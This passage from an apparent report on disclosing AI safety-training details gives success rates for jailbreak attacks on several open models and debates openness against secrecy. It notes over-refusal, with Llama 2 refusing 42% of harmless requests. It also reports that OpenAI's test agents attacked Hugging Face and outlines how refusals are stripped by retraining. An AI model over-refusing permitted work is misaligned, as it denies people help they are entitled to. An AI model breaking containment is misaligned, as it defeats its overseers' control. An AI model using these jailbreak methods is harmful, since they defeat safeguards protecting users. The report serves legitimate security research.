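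| Model | Direct attack, AdvBench | Direct attack, OR-Bench | Harmless OR-Bench requests refused without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 62% | 67% | 4% |
| Gemma 2 | 66% | 63% | 23% |
| Granite 3.1 | 91% | 88% | 16% |
| Llama 2 | 22% | 12% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5 | 94% | 88% | 18% |

The direct attack succeeded against Granite and Qwen2.5 about nine times in ten, so a copy could add little. Llama 2 was much more resistant, but it also refused 42% of harmless requests, so its resistance may partly reflect a general tendency to refuse. The judge did not check whether answers were harmful, so the success rates count any answer that isn't a refusal, even a useless one.

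Noirot Ferrand and colleagues attribute the improvement on Llama 2 to a simpler goal. The direct attack tries to make the model begin with a particular phrase, while the attack on the copy only has to reverse the predicted decision. Leaving out the later layers also seems to have helped, because when the copy contained all of Llama 2, the search succeeded against it only about 20% of the time, even though the goal was equally simple. Extra computing doesn't explain the improvement, since attacking half a model takes less computing than attacking all of it.

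The experiment shows that someone can recover a useful part of what safety training did without knowing the developer's method. But the attacker needed the weights, and each copy was tested on the model it came from. Someone with the weights can also retrain the model or edit out its refusals, which usually works better.

The results reveal much less about the training recipe. The two Gemma models had similar attack success rates, and Noirot Ferrand and colleagues suggest that Google may have trained them in similar ways. That is reasonable, but many different recipes could produce similar rates.

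Someone who also has the base model can recover more, including the implicit reward and, as in Yang and colleagues' audit, an approximate training path. Neither reveals the developer's actual reward model or data.

### Evidence from real misuse

Experiments show what an attacker could do with training details, but not how often real attackers use them. An incident report could help answer that question if it established what the attacker knew and whether the attack would have failed, or taken longer, without that knowledge. Investigators would find the second especially hard because they cannot rerun the incident with a less informed attacker.

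In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on isolation alone to contain highly capable models. The attack came from OpenAI's own agents, so it provides no evidence about whether an outsider could use a model's training recipe to get past its refusals.

Counts of publicly shared models with their refusals removed could show how often people remove safety training and which models they choose. But a large count would not show that anyone had used a model's training recipe, because the standard methods work on many models without any knowledge of their recipes. A model's popularity could also depend more on its size or usefulness than on how much its developer had published.

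Developers are in the best position to know about misuse of closed models, since they can see the prompts. But according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, they are especially secretive about how people use their models and with what effects. AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026) describes how Partnership on AI tried to track this by reviewing more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. It assessed 13 developers on practices that included reporting incidents and policy violations. A review of public documents can't count the incidents that developers keep private.

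Even if no public incident report mentioned attackers using training details, that would prove little about how often they do. Suppose, using invented figures, that attackers used training details in 10% of incidents, and that investigators discovered and published this in 5% of those cases. Each incident report would then have a 0.5% chance of mentioning it, and the chance that none of 100 independent reports did would be 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. If attackers used training details in half of all incidents, that chance would fall to about 8%. Finding no mention in 100 reports would therefore be fairly good evidence that the practice is not very common, but weak evidence that it is rare. The real rate of discovery could be even lower than 5%.

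### The dispute over disclosure

Supporters of openness argue that publishing training details helps people find flaws sooner, because more people can look for them and outsiders have less reason to overlook them. Several studies of published defences support the claim that outsiders find flaws. With released code, Yang and colleagues found an error in SecAlign's original tests, and Qi, Wei and colleagues showed that RepNoise could fail against an attack its designers had tried.

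It is less clear that openness helps people find flaws sooner. Nobody has compared how long outsiders take with how long a well-funded internal team would. Publication also doesn't guarantee that anyone will look for flaws. Researchers may prefer to study a popular model or a new defence, and attackers may choose whichever product is valuable to break.

Finding a flaw also helps defenders only if they can act on it, and a developer cannot recall weights it has released. It therefore makes sense to invite outside testing of open-weight models before their release.

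The argument for withholding training details is that it gives the developer time to notice an attacker or replace the defence. It is strongest when secrecy has few drawbacks, because a developer can release a document later but can't reliably withdraw one it has published.

How long secrecy delays an attacker depends on what the developer hides. Yang and colleagues' audit of SecAlign showed that withholding checkpoints can make a large difference against some attacks, although releasing the base model undid most of that benefit. Hiding MELON's design gave little protection against a capable search. Concealing the name of the training algorithm probably helps even less, because generic retraining removed refusals from models whose developers had used different methods. These studies measured success rates and search steps, so they don't show how many days or months a developer would gain.

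Withholding training details also harms defenders. If the details leak to attackers but stay hidden from independent researchers, the people most likely to report a flaw cannot study them. A developer may also become too confident in a defence that nobody outside the company has tried to break.

Developers can share training details with selected outsiders without publishing them. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes agreements that OpenAI signed in November 2026 with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on what they are assessing, staff from these organisations can see checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the researchers responsible. Apollo is sending a team of six to work inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports.

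The terms are meant to protect both confidentiality and the independence of the findings. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions, though readers may still have to accept a claim without seeing all the evidence for it. thezvi welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors, but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

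This arrangement keeps the benefit of secrecy against most attackers while allowing some outside scrutiny, though by far fewer people than publication would. It also increases the number of people who could leak the details. Apollo's assessment is about whether models might secretly work against their developers, so it will not directly measure how much a training recipe helps someone write a jailbreak. An assessor with similar access could test this under controlled conditions without publishing the recipe.
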